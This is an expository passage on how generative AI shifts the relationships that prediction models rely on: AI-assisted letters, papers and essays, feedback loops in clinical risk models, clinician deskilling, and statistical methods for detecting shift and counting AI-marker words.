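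Time spent on a letter remained informative here too. Most workers sent the tool's draft with little or no change. When the same worker spent one standard deviation longer on editing, the chance of an offer was 0.31 percentage points higher, which is about half the average offer rate for letters written with the tool. Workers may spend longer on the jobs that suit them best, so the editing itself may not have caused the increase.

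Recruiters may also be less impressed by AI's improvements than a scoring model would be. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mainly in the standard parts of the letter, which had less influence on recruiters. A model that scored the letter as a whole could easily give these improvements too much weight. When recruiters learned that applicants had used language models, they placed more value on good letters written without AI.

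### Complex prose in scientific papers

In science, the relation between a paper's writing and its quality appears to have reversed. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before or without journal publication. The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024 and cover the natural sciences, the social sciences, law and the humanities. They classed a paper as AI-assisted if it was posted after ChatGPT's release and its abstract was worded like GPT-3.5's rewrites of older abstracts.

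Their main measure of style was a standard readability formula with the sign reversed, so that higher scores mean harder text. Kusumegi and colleagues computed it from each abstract as

complexity = 1.015 · (words / sentences) + 84.6 · (syllables / words) − 206.835

Lengthening the average sentence from 20 to 25 words adds about 5 points to a text's complexity score, and raising the average word from 1.8 to 1.9 syllables adds about 8. Neither measures the quality of the research, but earlier studies had found that complex writing tended to accompany better work, perhaps because authors who had spent years on a problem could describe it more precisely.

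Kusumegi and colleagues used publication as a proxy for quality, checking whether preprints posted since 2023 had been published by a journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex abstracts were more likely to have been published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The reversal appeared in all three repositories they used and remained after they adjusted for field and month of posting. They also found it with other features of style, including promotional language.

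Publication is a rough measure of quality, since a good preprint from early 2024 may still have been in review that June. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore checked the result on 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference that publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. When they used reviewers' scores to measure quality, the relationship was again positive for unassisted papers and negative for assisted ones.

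A tool that selected promising papers by their complex prose would therefore tend to pick the weaker ones among those written with AI. As with the employer's letters, it could keep the old rule for unassisted papers only if it could identify them.

The classification uses only abstracts and almost certainly misses authors who heavily edited a model's text. Authors also chose whether to use AI, so the two groups may differ in experience, fluency in English or how rushed they were. Kusumegi and colleagues compared assisted and unassisted papers that were all posted from 2023 onwards, which is weaker evidence of concept shift than comparing the same kind of author before and after.

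They conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak research. That is plausible, but the data allow at least two other explanations. Among assisted papers, complexity may partly indicate how much of the text the model rewrote, and authors who leave more of the writing to a model may also take less care elsewhere. Alternatively, reviewers may recognise AI prose, dislike it and mark the paper down regardless of the research. In the second case, the label would have changed even though the quality of the papers might not have.

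Kusumegi and colleagues also worry about a large increase in polished but weak papers, partly because researchers appeared to post between 36% and 60% more preprints after adopting AI, depending on the repository. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) casts serious doubt on that increase. The original analysis dated adoption to the first month in which the detector flagged one of a researcher's papers. If each paper has a chance p of being flagged, a month with n papers has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of containing a flagged one, so the method tends to date adoption to a month with many papers. It also ensures that no earlier month contains a flagged paper, which makes output before adoption look unusually low. When Renault and colleagues flagged papers at random, they still found an apparent increase of 0.30 on a log scale,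 compared with 0.36 when they used a detector. The reversed sign is unaffected because it does not depend on adoption dates, but the size of any increase in papers remains unknown.

### Essays that improve and count for less

In university admissions, both the essays and readers' reactions to them have changed over time. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) covers 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Each application included five essays, and from 2023 applicants had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI. A commercial detector flagged almost no essays from the three years before ChatGPT could have had much effect. In 2025 it flagged at least one essay as mainly AI-written for 56% of applicants, and for 69% of those from abroad.

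The quality of applicants' essays rose sharply after ChatGPT's release. Isley and colleagues had a language model grade seven aspects of each essay and weighted the grades to match the ratings of five admissions officers. Most of the improvement was in grammar, style and clarity, with smaller gains in substance. The improvement remained when they adjusted for the applicants' other qualifications, so a change in who applied is unlikely to explain it.

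Applicants who used AI to write better essays did not gain an advantage. In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each AI-written essay was associated with a 7.7 percentage point lower chance of admission. Most of that gap reflected other differences between applicants, and adjusting for about 400 characteristics reduced it to 1.5 points. Adjusting for essay quality as well raised it to 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 points for a typical applicant who used AI. A model fitted to decisions from 2020 to 2022 would probably have overrated these applicants, because it would have predicted a higher chance of admission for good essays and had no examples of readers discounting AI-written ones.

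The programme did not screen essays with a detector, so any penalty had to come from the readers' own suspicions. To test this, Isley and colleagues asked the five officers to judge whether essays were written by a person or by AI. Given one essay of each kind, the officers would have picked out the AI-written one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. They gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even after adjustment for the essay's graded quality and for whether the detector had flagged it. An applicant who didn't use AI could therefore get a lower rating because her essay read as if she had.

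This is concept shift in the admission decision, but it doesn't show how well the essays now reflect applicants' abilities. Isley and colleagues argue that AI has weakened the link between an essay and how its author writes unaided. That seems likely, but they had no samples of unaided writing to test it. Unmeasured differences between applicants could also explain some of the penalty. They left out the 2025 decisions because the programme had overhauled its admissions process after seeing their results. A model trained on the 2024 decisions might therefore have been outdated within a year, for a reason that appears nowhere in the applications.

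The change may also differ between groups. Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, studied 81,663 applications to a selective American university from 2020 to 2024. Applicants whose essays showed more signs of AI had a lower predicted chance of admission, and the association was stronger for those who had received a fee waiver because of low income. It remained after adjusting for grades, test scores and features of style. Since Lee and colleagues estimated AI use from the text and compared applicants within the 2024 cycle, they can't show that AI caused the difference. But if it did, using the same correction for every essay would correct too little for poorer applicants and too much for the rest.

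### Has anyone tested an old model on new writing?

These studies all measure how writing relates to outcomes. None of them measured how many mistakes a model trained before ChatGPT makes on later applications or papers. A real scoring model might do better than the calculations above imply, because it would use many features besides polish or tailoring, and some of them, such as work history, may still predict outcomes as well as before. It might also do worse if it had learned to rely on several kinds of polish that all lost their predictive value at the same time.

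A direct test would train a model on text and outcomes from, say, 2021 and then measure its errors on text from 2022 and from 2024. Models tend to lose accuracy with age, so the 2022 errors are needed as a baseline, and only the additional loss by 2024 could be due to AI. Such tests appear to be rare in essay scoring, hiring and content moderation, where models decide which posts break a site's rules. Limited access to data is probably one reason. Even Galdin and Silbert, who could use Freelancer.com's internal records, had agreed not to publish its actual hiring rates.

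The nearest example comes from essay scoring. In *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation*, Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of scoring model on essays by people, then had them score essays by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The dataset contained 15,437 human essays and 3,023 machine-written ones, in six genres. The most accurate scorers on human essays were built on BERT and RoBERTa, language models trained on large amounts of general text before they were trained to grade. These scorers rated the machine-written essays 10 to 15% higher on average than the human ones. Older kinds of model, including those based on hand-picked features such as word length and spelling errors, rated the human essays considerably higher than the machine-written ones.

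A difference in average scores is not by itself an error, since the machine-written essays may really have been better or worse than the students' essays. But some scorers rated them higher on average and others rated them lower, so at least one group must have been wrong about which set was better. The training essays did not reveal this error because none of them was written by a machine. A school that chose the scorer most accurate on past student essays would have picked one of the models that gave GPT's essays higher average scores.

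Bevilacqua and colleagues found that these scorers focused particularly on certain words that occurred only in the machine-written essays. The researchers suggest that familiarity may explain this, because BERT, RoBERTa and the GPT models were trained on overlapping text. If they are right, a scorer might give an essay a higher score for resembling the text the scorer was first trained on, regardless of the quality of the argument.

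However, their test used text written entirely by machines in 2023, whereas schools today also receive essays that students wrote with AI help. Measuring whether old scorers overrate such essays, and by how much, would require essays that students hand in now, graded both by teachers who know how each one was written and by teachers who don't.

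## What happens to medical predictions once clinicians act on them?

A medical model can fail because doctors use it as intended, unlike old hiring and admissions models, which can fail because applicants have new tools. A hospital predicts a patient's risk so that somebody can lower it. If a doctor succeeds, the record shows a good outcome, and that record may later help train the next model.

Let y = 1 stand for a harmful event, such as kidney failure, and let π(x) be the share of patients with characteristics x whom doctors treat. The event rate in the hospital's records is then

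P(y=1|x) = π(x) · P(y=1|x, treated) + (1 − π(x)) · P(y=1|x, untreated)

A model that influences treatment changes π(x), which changes P(y|x) even if the patients, the disease and the treatment itself stay the same. This is concept shift caused by the hospital's own model.

### Three rounds with the same kind of patient

Suppose 100 patients with the same x arrive in each round. Without treatment, 40% of them would have the event, and treatment halves that risk. The hospital treats anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%, and after each round it retrains the model on that round's patients.

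| Round | Training data | Predicted risk | Do doctors treat? | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Earlier, untreated patients | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| 2 | Patients from round 1 | 20% | No | 40 |
| 3 | Patients from round 2 | 40% | Yes | 20 |

Acting on the model's predictions prevents 20 events in round 1, but an audit would find that only 20 events happened when the model predicted 40. The model appears to overestimate risk, so the hospital retrains it. The new prediction of 20% is correct for patients who receive the treatment, but the hospital reads it as their risk without treatment and stops treating them. The number of events rises back to 40. Retraining on those patients restores the prediction of 40%, and the cycle starts again. Each version fits its training data but is wrong by a factor of two for the patients it is used on.

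Keeping the older records as well would not help much. The original 100 patients and the 100 from round 1 had 60 events between them, so a model trained on both groups would predict a 30% risk. No patient has that risk, with or without treatment, and treatment would still stop because 30% is not above the threshold.

In real hospitals, doctors treat some patients without prompting and ignore some alerts, so the predicted risk would drift instead of jumping between two values. The theory of performative prediction addresses whether repeated retraining eventually leads to stable predictions.

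A model that warns of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure during an infection, could look inaccurate because doctors act on its warnings. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that forecasts low blood pressure within six hours. If doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure holds, the warning counts as a false alarm. More effective treatment therefore makes the model appear less accurate, and doctors may stop trusting it. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If they usually do, poor apparent accuracy may be a sign that the model is working.

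They also recommend "prediction under intervention", in which a model estimates the patient's risk under each possible treatment. In the example above, it would estimate a 40% risk without treatment and 20% with it, and retraining would not change either estimate. But the model needs data on comparable patients who did and did not receive the treatment. If doctors treat everyone with a high predicted risk, new records contain no untreated high-risk patients. If doctors choose whom to treat, they may pick the sickest, and the treatment will look less effective than it is. Data from randomised trials avoid these problems but are scarce.

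### A simulation with 130,000 admissions

Akhil Vaid and colleagues made an early attempt to estimate the damage from retraining with a simulation, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023. They used data from 130,000 critical care admissions to Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) in the first five days of intensive care. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results for three scenarios.

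| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | The model loses 9 to 39% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a kidney injury model, then trains a new model to predict death | The new model loses 8 to 15% of its specificity |
| A hospital introduces both models at the same time | Each lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28% |

Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom the model correctly classes as low-risk, so a loss of specificity means more false alarms. The loss probably occurs because treatment saves some patients who had serious warning signs, so the retraining data records them as survivors. The retrained model is then worse at distinguishing patients who will die from those who won't, and a hospital that still wants to catch most deaths has to accept more false alarms.

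In the second scenario, a new model can inherit the problem from an older one that predicts something else. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* uses sepsis as an example. A model that helps doctors prevent sepsis also prevents some deaths, which weakens the link in patient records between early signs of sepsis and death. A team that builds a mortality model from those records years later may not know that the sepsis model influenced them.

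The simulations show that retraining an ageing model on recent records, the usual remedy, can make it worse. The simulated losses depend in size on what the researchers assumed about how doctors respond and how well treatment works, so they are not evidence that any hospital's model has lost 39% of its specificity.

Vaid and colleagues recommended that health systems track the patients whose care a prediction has influenced, and warned that those patients' data may be unsuitable for training further models. But excluding those patients would skew the data, because the remaining patients would mostly be those the model rated low-risk and those whose doctors disagreed with its prediction. The tracking record is more useful if it also includes what the doctor did in response to the prediction.

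### Predictions that make themselves come true

In the three-round example, doctors treat the patients with the worst predicted outcomes, which makes the predictions less accurate. If doctors instead reserve treatment for the patients with the best predicted outcomes, their decisions can make the predictions come true.

Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of patients whose lungs have failed. ECMO is scarce and risky, so a hospital might withhold it from anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. In their hypothetical case, a model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant. The patient does not get ECMO and dies. From 2020 to 2025, the hospital turns down every similar patient, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance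 of survival for them. If ECMO improves, the hospital will not find out whether it could now save these patients, because none of them receives it.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a hospital monitoring its model may not see such harm as a loss of accuracy. The paper uses the area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of how well a model separates patients who will have an outcome from those who won't. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient from the first group above a random patient from the second, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

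Their main example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A medical centre that used to treat all of these patients decides to spare some of them the side effects by treating only those who a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. People with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The centre therefore withholds treatment from the patients who would gain most from it, and they die even sooner, which is consistent with the model's prediction.

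The invented numbers below compare this policy with a beneficial one, in which a clinic that previously treated nobody starts giving heart medication to people at high risk. Each case has two groups of 100 patients.

| | Withholding radiotherapy | Giving heart medication |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome | Surviving six months | Having a heart attack |
| Rate in the group whose treatment changes | Falls from 40% to 20% | Falls from 40% to 20% |
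| Rate in the other group | Stays at 60% | Stays at 10% |
| AUC before | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| AUC after | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Effect on patients | 20 more deaths | 20 fewer heart attacks |

Before the radiotherapy policy, the slow-growing group contained 60 of the 100 survivors and 40 of the 100 people who died, so the AUC was ½ + ½ · (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.60. After the policy, the group contained 60 of the 80 survivors and 40 of the 120 people who died, so the AUC was ½ + ½ · (0.75 − 0.33) = 0.71. The AUC rose because the policy pushed the two groups' outcomes further apart. The heart medication lowers the AUC because it brings the high-risk group's outcomes closer to those of the other patients. A hospital that judged the two models by AUC would therefore keep the radiotherapy model, whose use increased deaths from 100 to 120, and withdraw the heart model, whose use prevents heart attacks.

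The proof covers a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic that doctors previously ignored, and doctors used to treat either everyone or no one. After deployment, they treat only the group whose predicted probability is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. If treatment doesn't lower the chance of the predicted outcome in either group, the AUC can't fall after deployment. In the radiotherapy case, the predicted outcome is survival, so this condition holds for any treatment that harms neither group. The policy does harm if the group that loses the treatment would have benefited from it. Neither condition depends on how well the model performed on historical data, so testing it on old records from more hospitals would not reveal the danger.

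Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran numerical experiments in which treatment could help one group and hurt the other. In some of these, harmful policies raised the AUC, occasionally by more than 0.1, even though the treatment effects were not unusually strong. The researchers left to future work models with many variables and hospitals where doctors already treated only some patients. Most hospitals are in that position, so the results are better evidence that harmful policies can raise the AUC than of how often they do.

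They also proved, in the same setting, that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if doctors treat every group as they did before or the changes in treatment make no difference to the outcome. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients to whom it assigns a 40% risk go on to have the event. A model that stays calibrated has therefore not improved outcomes by changing treatment. In the three-round example, the first model stays calibrated only if the treatment doesn't work.

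The reverse does not follow, because forecasts also become too pessimistic for reasons other than clinicians acting on them. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. This looks just like round 1 on a national scale, but it could have arisen without any surgeon acting on the score. Anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved, surgeons may have become more willing to operate on riskier patients, and the mix of procedures had changed.

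### A score that Scottish doctors could already see

The developers of SPARRA, a score used across Scotland, had to deal with this problem. SPARRA estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for almost the whole population, and general practitioners can look it up to decide who needs extra care. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) presented version 4, which was trained on the records of about 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018. Version 3 had been in use since 2012–13, so its scores could already have affected those records.

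Version 4 predicted better on those records. The 50,000 people it ranked at highest risk included about 4,000 more who had an emergency admission than version 3's top 50,000 did. But doctors could see version 3's scores throughout the training period. If a high score led a doctor to arrange closer follow-up that kept the patient out of hospital, version 4 would learn to rate similar patients as low risk. Replacing version 3 would then remove the warning that had been protecting them, as in round 2 of the example.

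Liley and colleagues could not measure the size of this effect because every part of Scotland had the score. They did test whether a fixed model stayed accurate over time. A model trained on data up to May 2014 showed no significant decline in accuracy when it made predictions at five dates between 2015 and 2017. This result is reassuring about model ageing in general, but it doesn't show what would happen if version 3 were no longer available, because doctors had access to it during both the training and test periods.

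Ideally, a doctor would look at the version 3 score, act on it, and then look at version 4 to see what risk remained. Liley and colleagues considered this impractical and proposed showing doctors the higher of the two scores. Suppose version 3 puts a patient's risk at 40% and version 4, trained on data from patients who received extra care, puts it at 20%. The doctor would see 40%, so the extra care would continue.

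This rule gives up a little accuracy to avoid dangerous underestimates. Taking the higher of two imperfect estimates tends to overstate risk, and Liley and colleagues found a mild loss of both AUC and calibration. The rule also uses the higher score regardless of why the two differ, so if a better drug has halved the patient's risk since 2012, the doctor will still see the old figure. That seems acceptable when a high score leads to an extra appointment, but less so when it leads to a dangerous operation. The data for version 5 will still be distorted, because doctors will have acted on the combined score by then.

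### Do endoscopists get worse after using AI?

The doctors discussed so far responded to predictions without changing in any lasting way. But using AI may also leave some doctors less skilled when they work without it, which would make them AI-influenced people in the sense used here.

Evidence from colonoscopy has drawn attention to this. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not others, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI in the about three months before its introduction with those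 on AI-free days in the three months after.

In colonoscopies done without the AI system, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before they began using the system and 22.4% (145 of 648) afterward. The difference was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they had been in practice for 28 years on average. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the system and became less focused and motivated without it.

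The study can't distinguish a true loss of skill from lapses of attention on days when the usual markers are missing. Losing a fifth of one's detection rate in three months would be remarkably fast after decades of practice. Lapses of attention would fit that speed better and might be easier to reverse.

The study also can't establish that AI caused the fall in detection rates. The centres varied the use of AI by date only after they introduced it, so the before-and-after comparison wasn't randomised. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take many more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 of the relevant examinations before introducing AI and 1,382 afterwards, including those with AI. The later patients may have been healthier in ways that the adjustment missed, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37%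 of patients examined without AI across both periods. Chance may also have contributed, because the two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if those initial rates had been unusually high by luck.

In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, considers differences between the patients a major concern. She also points out that the study lacks withdrawal times, the time doctors spent examining the bowel as they pulled the camera out. If doctors were hurrying in early 2022, they would have found fewer adenomas even if AI had no effect. Detection rates were low to begin with, compared with an American target of 35%, so the result may not apply to better-performing centres.

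In the same patients, the average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas did not change. Most endoscopists found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before, but a few improved.

Other evidence suggests that AI does not make endoscopists worse. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed endoscopists at a single centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it "a reassuring signal". The study is useful to compare with the Polish one because it covered a longer period and included rooms without AI, though it too was observational. Together, the two studies leave open whether AI makes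 endoscopists worse, and the answer may depend on how they use it.

If the Polish result is real, it affects not only the 19 doctors' patients but also any model trained on their records. Suppose that 1,000 similar people have a colonoscopy without AI. The doctors would record an adenoma in 284 of them at the old rate and 224 at the new one. The 60 people missed because of the drop would still have adenomas, but the doctors would record that they found none. A model trained on these records to predict who has adenomas would underestimate the risk, and the developer wouldn't notice because the predictions would match the labels. Older records, from before the AI system, would be more accurate.

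Trials of AI could be misleading for the same reason. The Polish doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the AI system arrived. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of patients on days with AI and 22.4% on days without it. Comparing only the two later rates makes AI look like an improvement, even though both are lower than the original rate. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group had already been exposed to it. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without checking whether that was true in each trial.

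### Notes that a clinician didn't write alone

AI scribes draft a clinical note from a recording of the consultation, and the clinician then checks and signs it. The final note can differ from the one the clinician would have written alone after the same consultation. This matters for any model trained on older notes that clinicians wrote themselves, because a clinician's choice of what to write down is itself informative.

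Clinicians' recording habits can affect the data. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, examined by 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals. The share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20%, depending on the clinician. A later survey showed that clinicians who reported high rates had asked about it more thoroughly, and that clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A blank in the record might therefore mean that the patient didn't use the therapy, or that nobody asked.

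A scribe could change the meaning of many such entries at once. Suppose doctors used to note poor sleep only when it worried them, which happened with 10 patients in 100, and 5 of those 10 later needed hospital care. A scribe notes it for all 40 patients who mention it, and 8 of them later need care. The risk among patients with "poor sleep" in their notes has dropped from 50% to 20%, although the patients are as ill as before. A model trained on the old notes would overestimate the risk for most of them.

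The fuller notes might still be better for training a new model. Van Calster and colleagues point out that more careful measurement can make an existing model less accurate, because the model learned from cruder measurements. Their point is about clinical measurements in general, and the sleep example applies it to scribes. A hospital could measure the effect directly by having clinicians write their own notes for a sample of consultations that a scribe also records, then running the same model on both versions. Since the patients and their outcomes would be identical, any difference in the model's errors would come from the notes.

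## How can the shift be detected and traced to AI?

If a hospital runs its model on both an AI scribe's notes and clinicians' own notes from the same consultations, it knows what caused any difference in the results, because it set up the comparison. Most developers have only an archive that has changed over time. They have to establish whether the new data differ from the old in a way that matters to their model (detection) and whether AI systems caused the difference (attribution). Detection may be enough for routine maintenance, but the cause matters more when a developer is choosing a remedy.

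### Comparing old data with new

The simplest check is a two-sample test, which measures how easily chance could explain a difference between two sets of records. Suppose the employer from the hiring example draws 200 letters from 2021 and 200 from 2026, and finds that 100 of the old letters and 185 of the new ones are tailored to the job, a gap of 42.5 percentage points. The employer then pools all 400 letters, splits them at random into two sets of 200, calculates the gap again, and repeats this 999 times. If no random split produces a gap as large as the real one, the p-value is 1/1,000, and chance is a poor explanation.

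Even a tiny shift can produce a small p-value if the sample is large. With a million letters from each year, a rise from 50% to 50.2% would be statistically significant but make no practical difference. The test also covers only the feature the employer thought to measure, whereas letters can change in thousands of ways.

A classifier can search for differences more broadly. The employer labels each letter "old" or "new", trains a model on half of them to predict the label, and tests it on the other half, with equal numbers from each year. Accuracy near 50% means that the classifier found no visible shift, though a better classifier might find one. Higher accuracy also indicates how large the shift is. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, use the following limit for telling human text from machine-written text, but it holds for any two distributions:

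accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If only tailoring had changed, TV would be 0.925 − 0.50 = 0.425, and no classifier could exceed about 71% accuracy on average. Conversely, 71% accuracy on fresh letters implies a distance of at least about 0.42.

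The classifier may pick up differences that don't matter, such as a new file format or the name of a product launched in 2025. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, had a similar problem when they studied 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Papers in the health and life sciences seemed to grow more alike in topic, especially after 2022. Much of the similarity came from standard passages about licensing and authors' roles, and the trend weakened considerably once the researchers removed 105 stock terms. A developer who finds a shift should therefore check which features the classifier relies on before changing the model.

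Developers can measure the damage more directly by calculating the unchanged model's error on labelled examples from each year. Ren and colleagues did this with a detector of machine-written text, trained on sentences from 2010 scientific abstracts and a language model's rewrites of them. The detector correctly classified 85.9% of human sentences from 2010, but only 73.4% of those from 2020. ChatGPT did not exist in that decade, so ordinary changes in scientific writing must explain the drop.

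### Changes that the inputs don't show

Two-sample tests and old-versus-new classifiers usually compare only the inputs, so they miss concept shift. In the three-round hospital example, the number of harmful events doubled and then halved, but P(x) never changed, so no classifier could have distinguished one round's patients from another's from the inputs.

A developer needs recent outcome labels to detect concept shift. The employer's model gives applicants with tailored letters a 70% chance of doing well, but the true figure is now 51%. If the employer follows up about 50 recruits who sent such letters, it has roughly an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the 5% significance level. So a modest number of labels can be enough, if they are recent and come from a random sample. The year-long wait for outcomes is harder to avoid. An early performance review could give some warning, but the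 employer would first have to check that it predicts the later outcome.

New labels can mislead if the people who assign them have changed. The employer could test for this by mixing some 2021 reports, with the dates removed, into the work that managers rate today. If the old reports now get lower marks than they did in 2021, the managers' standards have risen.

### Counting surplus words

Text contains a more specific signal, because chatbots overuse certain words. During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists estimated the pandemic's toll by comparing the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years, without having to determine why each person died. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to word frequencies in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from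 2010 to 2024.

Researchers calculated the share of abstracts that contained each word in each year. To estimate the expected share for 2024, they extended a straight line through the 2021 and 2022 shares. The observed share for "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. If authors writing without AI used the word at the expected rate, at least 5.2% of abstracts must have been written or edited with a language model.

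Counting abstracts that contain any word from a set gives a higher minimum estimate than counting those that contain one particular word. Kobak and colleagues found an excess of 13.6 percentage points for a set of 291 rare words and 13.4 for a set of ten common ones, including "crucial" and "insights". They averaged the two and concluded that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts. The true share could be much higher, since a model may edit an abstract without adding any of these words.

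More recent estimates are far higher, partly because of a better formula. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, let β be the share of texts written with AI help and m the share of those texts that contain a given word. The observed share is then

q = (1 − β) · h + β · m

which rearranges to

β = (q − h) / (m − h) ≥ (q − h) / (1 − h)

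The inequality holds because m is unknown but can't exceed 1. In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. The old method subtracts one from the other and gives a lower bound of 17%, which is too low because a third of the assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway. The new method gives 0.17 / 0.67 = 25%.

If the set of words is large, nearly every assisted text contains at least one of them, so m is close to 1 and the bound is close to the true share. Holzwarth and colleagues tried sets of different sizes, discarded those with large statistical errors and took the highest remaining bound as their estimate. They applied this method to 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers.

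| Estimated share with AI assistance | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The 31% for 2024 abstracts is more than double the earlier 13.5%, and Holzwarth and colleagues think this is because the old method underestimated. The 89% is the share of papers with signs of AI help in any main section, so the share of text written or edited with AI is smaller. In random 255-word passages from the December papers, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

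Estimated use of AI tools was also much lower in mainly English-speaking countries (37% of full papers in 2025) than elsewhere (72%). The real difference may be smaller. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may use the tools as often but be better at noticing and deleting odd words, which would keep this method from detecting their use.

Evidence from other languages is growing. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) applied the subtraction method to Korean and found lower bounds of 7.8% for 2024, 20.6% for 2025 and 33.0% for 2026. In 2023, the excess for the best single word was no larger than the excess found in the paper's placebo checks.

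In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its endings with the journalists'. In English, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 endings and the journalists in 16. He then took the 20 words the model overused most in each language and compared how often they appeared in news from 2020–2021, before ChatGPT, and from 2023–2024, after its release. These words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages, and their frequency rose by an average of 15.1% across all 34. The frequency of words that the model and the journalists had used equally often fell by 4.5%.

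The overused words became rarer in eight languages, even though they became more common on average. The news collection may also have covered different outlets in the later years, which would be composition change. But it would be odd for a change of outlets to favour the model's words in so many languages, and the comparison words make it less likely that such a change explains the whole rise.

Lists of marker words go out of date quickly. According to *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026), the share of abstracts containing "crucial" in journals from the publisher MDPI rose from 3.5% in 2022 to 9.9% in 2024, then fell to 7.9% in 2025. The share containing "enhance" kept rising, from 3.2% to 8.9% and then 11.6%. Someone still using a list from 2024 could mistake a change in which words are popular for a decline in the use of AI.

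The 89% estimate counts any paper with at least one marker word, so it could be high even if only a small part of the vocabulary had changed. Bekkerman and colleagues examined 14,484 common English words, counting inflected forms together. After 2022, 796 surged, 71 rose and then dropped, and 199 declined, among them "good" and "happen". They call the affected vocabulary negligible next to the dozens of millions of distinct words in the papers they studied. Most of those millions must be rare, however, and the affected words make up 7% of the common ones they tested. The change matters for an older model if the model relied on the affected words, as a scorer that rewards plain style might.

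### Estimating the mixture

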